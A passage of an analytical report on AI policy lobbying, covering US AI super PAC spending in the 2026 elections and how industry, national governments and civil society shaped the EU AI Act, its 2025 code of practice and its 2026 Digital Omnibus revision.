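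The spending also provoked a reaction inside the industry. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said through a spokesman that he wouldn't give again. Employees at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had meanwhile given more than $2 million to Public First's main super PAC. Most of the lobbying research treats money and cohesion as separate advantages, but here a lack of cohesion cost the network a sum equal to a third of what its super PACs had raised.

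### Can the threat of spending silence lawmakers?

A super PAC could lose elections and still achieve its aims if politicians avoid the issue it campaigns on. Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight said Leading the Future meant to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety". Kovacevich, who is friendlier to the industry, also thinks the money was partly a signal to other politicians. Leicht wrote that party leaders in Congress were encouraging members to take no position on AI, and that some candidates, whom he did not name, had stopped discussing it.

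Most of the visible evidence suggests otherwise. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who wanted AI safety rules as "far from silenced" after the June primaries. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress. According to Citation Needed's totals, nearly all of Leading the Future's negative spending, $8.2 million, was against Bores. A legislator who watched the whole election season could reasonably conclude that the network seldom carries out its threat.

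But a threat is least likely to deter champions such as Wiener. A lawmaker might think that sponsoring an AI bill carries a 5% risk of an $8 million campaign against her, and that such a campaign would do her 10 points of political damage. Her expected loss is 0.5 points, so she will still sponsor a bill worth 3 points to her but will drop one worth 0.4. The threat therefore works on lukewarm supporters, and a bill needs many of them to pass. This effect is hard to observe because they never announce the bills they decided not to write.

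Unspent money may be enough to maintain the threat. Leading the Future still had $34 million in October, and in June two committees funded by Meta held $65 million that they had not begun to spend. Researchers could look for an effect by counting members' AI bills and speeches before and after August 2025, and comparing members who faced a difficult primary with those who didn't. If the threat works, the counts should have fallen more among members who faced a difficult primary.

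Spending in safe seats may also buy access to the winners. Field experiments have found that congressional offices give donors more meetings, and candidates helped by a super PAC may feel a similar obligation. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that no AI law can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. If the network wanted to stop a bill, it would need to persuade only some of the 41 winners it supported.

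### Public opinion as a rival explanation

In NBC's November exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. In March, 57% had told NBC that its risks outweighed its benefits, but the two questions differ too much to measure a change in opinion. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. If politicians were simply following voters, they would have moved towards regulation whichever network had more money or better connections.

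The effect on the congressional results is less certain. The pollster David Shor ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in the autumn, up from 29th in June. More than half of voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their decision, but voters can have many major factors and still choose their usual party. Democrats such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas campaigned against data centres and won, but many Democrats with other priorities also won.

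Guardrails Alliance commissioned a poll of over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from an AI super PAC. The sponsor wanted this answer, and people tend to disapprove of almost any interest group's money when a pollster asks about it directly. In Florida's 25th district, where each candidate had received help from one of the networks, voters re-elected Moskowitz, the Democrat whom the industry network had supported. Party seems to have mattered more to them than the money.

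A researcher could separate the effect of AI money from the national swing by comparing candidates of the same party in similar districts. If Republicans backed by Leading the Future lost more ground since 2024 than other Republicans did, AI money probably hurt them. The national swing would be enough to explain the loss if both groups lost the same amount. Nobody seems to have published this comparison yet.

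Public opinion explains the candidates' positions better than it explains who won. Lasher owed neither network anything and promised regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after his victory. Donalds accepted the industry's help in Florida and then supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, stayed closer to the network's position, stressing American innovation while acknowledging concerns.

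Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the super PACs. But campaign promises are easy to make, and most voters will never hear how their representative voted on an amendment about audits. The industry's money is more likely to influence policy during committee work after an election than it was in a year of intense public attention.

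## The EU AI Act and its later revision

Private campaign money plays a much smaller part in EU politics than in American politics, so the EU can show how far resources and ties matter largely without it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, must then agree on a text, usually in closed negotiations called trilogues. A group can lobby Commission officials before a draft exists, members of Parliament afterwards and its own government throughout.

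The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software used to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Separate rules cover general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

### What groups wanted in 2020

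Before drafting the law, the Commission held a public consultation from February to June 2020. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed the answers to its questionnaire. They removed unidentified respondents, private citizens and organisations outside the EU, which left 505 of 1,216 responses. Respondents rated six worries about AI, such as discrimination, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The researchers averaged the ratings in each set of six.

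| Type of respondent | Number | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Universities and research institutes | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and less supportive of strict rules, but most still thought binding requirements were important. The gap was wider in countries with strong commercial AI sectors. The predicted business score for mandatory requirements fell from about 4.4 where the sector was weakest to about 4.1 where it was strongest.

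The study measured what groups wanted, not what they achieved. Its scale also couldn't distinguish moderate demands from strict ones, because most non-business groups scored close to the maximum. Companies also risk little by calling human oversight important before anyone has defined it. Tallberg and colleagues observe that businesses usually argue for more voluntary and less stringent rules when they lobby policymakers.

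In *What Survives Legalisation*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) used the longer position papers from the same consultation, keeping 326 of 440 after filtering by language and content. A rule-based search for phrases linked to themes such as fundamental rights, innovation or oversight matched about 9% of sentences. Lake then used a standard clustering method to group organisations that stressed similar themes.

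The six resulting groups cut across the usual divide between industry and civil society. The largest, which Lake calls technical governance-oriented, mixed companies, universities, NGOs and public authorities that cared about standards, certification and risk assessment. Even the rights-oriented group was only 43.5% NGOs, with about 14.5% each from business and academia. The industry-oriented group was less mixed, at about 70% companies and business associations.

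Lake compared each group's themes with those of the Commission's 2020 policy paper and the final Act. From the policy paper to the Act, similarity to the official text fell least for the technical group and most for the industry and innovation groups. Lake's explanation is that a law has to assign duties and procedures, so ideas already expressed in those terms survive better than broad hopes for rights or growth, whoever proposes them.

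That is plausible, but the measure compares subjects more than positions. Suppose a law devotes 20% of its relevant text to rights and 80% to oversight. A company and a charity whose papers are divided the same way both get the maximum similarity of 1, even if the company wants lighter oversight and the charity wants stricter oversight. A group that writes 80% about rights and 20% about oversight scores only 0.47, although it may support every clause of the law. Lake partly addresses this problem by counting explicit complaints about regulatory burden as a separate theme.

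The groups aren't quite advocacy coalitions either, since the thesis has no evidence that their members coordinated. Lake also chose the number of groups in advance, although five groups gave nearly the same result as six. The finding therefore supports the modest conclusion that an organisation's type is a poor guide to which problems it emphasised in 2020.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

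Industry tried to influence the Act before the first draft. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) that large technology companies pressed the Commission to let developers assess their own high-risk systems. It also says industry representatives dominated the Commission's expert group on AI.

*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) explains that the 2021 proposal hardly touched general-purpose models because it based a system's risk level on its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made that gap hard to ignore. When Parliament adopted a stricter position in June 2023, about 150 business executives signed an open letter asking for laxer rules.

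That autumn, negotiators were making progress on a tiered system with stricter duties for more powerful models, but in November France, Germany and Italy objected. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), they were under pressure from their domestic AI companies. Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reports that their joint paper, which Reuters saw, supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under their proposal, developers would have published technical information about their models but faced no penalties at first. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* adds that the three countries wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

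They didn't get their main demand. Under the deal of December 2023, every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047.

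Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) nevertheless described the deal as a major victory for the largest technology companies and said that they and two European start-ups had captured the process. Whether it was a victory depends on the comparison, because the final rules were weaker than Parliament wanted but much stricter than the 2021 proposal, which had almost no rules for these models. *Taxonomy to Regulation* makes the narrower and more convincing claim that the three governments obtained the open-source exceptions.

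### How national governments changed the balance

The two start-ups were France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Mistral was founded in 2023 and opened its lobbying office that summer, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023). It could not have outspent Google or Microsoft, but it had the support of President Emmanuel Macron. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes his lobbying for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral as "overt".

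The Council's voting rules made such support valuable. At least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. France, Germany and Italy have about 47% of the population, so they needed only one more country. In the study of 98 American issues, too, allies in government predicted success better than money did.

Some of the pressure came from larger companies, whose chief executives toured European capitals that year. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, a commentary critical of the industry, reports that officials from the three countries met technology companies in October. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, then called for "innovation-friendly regulation". The meeting is good evidence that companies had access to officials, but weaker evidence that they changed the governments' minds, because ministers who wanted a European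 rival to OpenAI had their own reasons to object. Italy joined the other two countries although it had no developer as prominent as Mistral.

These governments weakened the Act but still voted for it. *Empires of Exceptionalism*, by Lee-Makiyama and Lozano, compares the Act with SB 1047 and argues that inaction would have harmed the EU more than it harmed California, because separate national laws could have split the EU's single market. Their think tank favours free markets and is sceptical of the Act, but this argument doesn't depend on that view. An EU regulation largely displaces national rules on the same subject, so companies had a reason to accept the Act. It offered them the single rulebook that their American counterparts failed to get from Congress, though with stricter rules.

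### The 2025 code of practice

Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May, but the text left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a code of practice. Companies can sign the code voluntarily as a recognised way to show that they comply with the law. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), more than a thousand participants from industry, universities and civil society spent nine months on the code, with independent experts as chairs. One chair was Yoshua Bengio, who had testified to US senators about AI risk in 2023, so safety researchers had a prominent role in the drafting.

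*Regulating AI Agents* points out that the Act gives model developers the leading role in writing the code of practice and everyone else a supporting one. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the text. The US government also wrote to the European Commission to oppose the code.

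By early 2026, 24 developers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, though it remains bound by the Act itself. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper. Its refusal suggests that the final code still contained duties a company would rather avoid, but the others may have signed either because the terms were reasonable or because lobbying had made them easy to accept.

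### The 2026 revision

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published a report on Europe's competitiveness that criticised the Act and EU data protection law. Companies then campaigned for a delay, and the Commission proposed one in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the proposal with industry lobbying papers and finds close matches. The law that Parliament and the Council adopted matches those papers less closely.

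| Subject | What industry groups asked for | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | At least 12 months after technical standards appear | A delay of almost a year and a half | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts |
| Registering systems that a company itself judges not to be high-risk | No registration | Delete the duty | Duty apparently kept in a changed form |
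| The Act as a whole | Meta wanted a pause | No pause | No pause |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No request listed | No ban | Banned from December 2026 |

The evidence for the entry on registration is indirect. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists changes to the requirement, and the law firm Lewis Silkin still advises companies to keep registration on their checklists in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Industrial machinery is also exempt from the Act's direct application, although the Commission can add AI requirements through the separate machinery rules, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

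The plan to end registration is better evidence of industry lobbying than the delay is. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the law's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Companies would have struggled to comply without standards, so some delay was likely even without lobbying. Late standards can't explain the plan to end registration, though a Commission eager to cut paperwork might have thought of it unprompted. Lawmakers apparently reversed that plan, but not the delay.

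Support fell as the text changed. Parliament backed its own version in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In June it approved the compromise with the Council by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, found growing divisions, especially among French members. The far-right Patriots group refused to support the compromise, and many French centrists and Socialists abstained.

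The revision took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Opponents of regulation in the American cases usually benefited when lawmakers did nothing, but in the EU the high-risk duties would have begun unless lawmakers acted. Companies therefore needed a new law, and they got one within nine months. This is a clearer success for the industry than anything it obtained from Congress.

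The revision was still limited. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says Brussels mainly gave itself more time. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* likewise says that the core requirements haven't changed.

As of December 2026, most of the Act apart from the high-risk duties is in force. The original bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of those models, and companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The high-risk duties will not apply for another year or more, which leaves time for another attempt to weaken them. Meta has already said that the Digital Omnibus "falls significantly short", according to LobbyControl's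 *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

### Budgets, meetings and results

Organisations that lobby the EU declare their budgets in its Transparency Register. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used the register to calculate that the digital industry's yearly lobbying spending rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. Meta declared more than €10 million, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million in LobbyControl's 2026 count. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* cites the two groups' estimate of 890 full-time technology lobbyists in Brussels, up from 699 in 2023.

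The campaign groups also published the figures on access below, the last of which LobbyControl took from the news outlet Table.media.

| Form of access | Business | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Commission officials' meetings on AI, 2023 | 86% | 14% at most |
| Attendance at five Commission workshops on the Digital Omnibus | 114 of 138 | 9 of 138 |
| Meetings with commissioners' private offices on all subjects, 2025 | 69% | 16% |

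The groups that compiled these numbers want tighter lobbying rules, and the register has faults. LobbyControl found at least 16 implausibly high entries among the 189 companies and associations declaring €1 million or more, and suspects others of declaring too little. The budgets cover all digital subjects, not just AI, and there is no comparable total for safety or rights groups. Still, errors in the register could hardly reverse such a large imbalance.

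The imbalance doesn't explain the results well. Business had 86% of the meetings in 2023 and 83% of the places at the later workshops, yet the industry got binding rules on its models in 2023 and the delay it wanted in 2026. Its budget had grown by a third by then, but the politics had changed more. Chatham House attributes the EU's turn from safety to competitiveness to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth. Companies encouraged the fear of a backlash. In February 2025 Meta's chief lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, said the company would ask for President Trump's help when it felt that EU rules discriminated against it.

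Meta also looked for new allies in Parliament. By January 2026 it had held 38 meetings with members of groups that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl class as far right, compared with one in the whole previous term. One of those groups, the Patriots, still withheld its support in June. Access had again not led to votes, but the Patriots may have wanted deeper cuts, so their decision doesn't prove that the meetings had no effect.

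### One coalition or two?

Safety researchers and rights groups shared some goals in 2023. The Future of Life Institute had campaigned for the Act to cover general-purpose models, and Corporate Europe Observatory attacked the three governments for resisting this. However, the German open-source non-profit LAION lobbied for lighter rules on open models.

Rights groups and AI safety researchers had less in common in the fight over the revision. It delayed rules for AI used in hiring, lending, policing and migration, which are rights groups' main concerns. The rules on the most powerful models, which matter most to safety researchers, had already taken effect and stayed in place. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cite protests by Amnesty International, Access Now and the digital rights groups EDRi and noyb, but name no AI safety organisation. Their article doesn't list every opponent,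 so safety groups may also have objected.

Lake's thesis can't show whether there was one coalition or two, because its main themes don't separate catastrophic risk from other safety concerns, and few organisations were writing about advanced models in 2020. The evidence better fits two coalitions that took the same side in 2023 than a single coalition. This could help explain the revision, because rights groups may have had to defend the high-risk rules without their former partners. Researchers could check by comparing the signatories of the 2023 open letters with those of the 2025 and 2026 letters, and by using the Commission's published meeting records to see whether the two kinds of group ever lobbied together.
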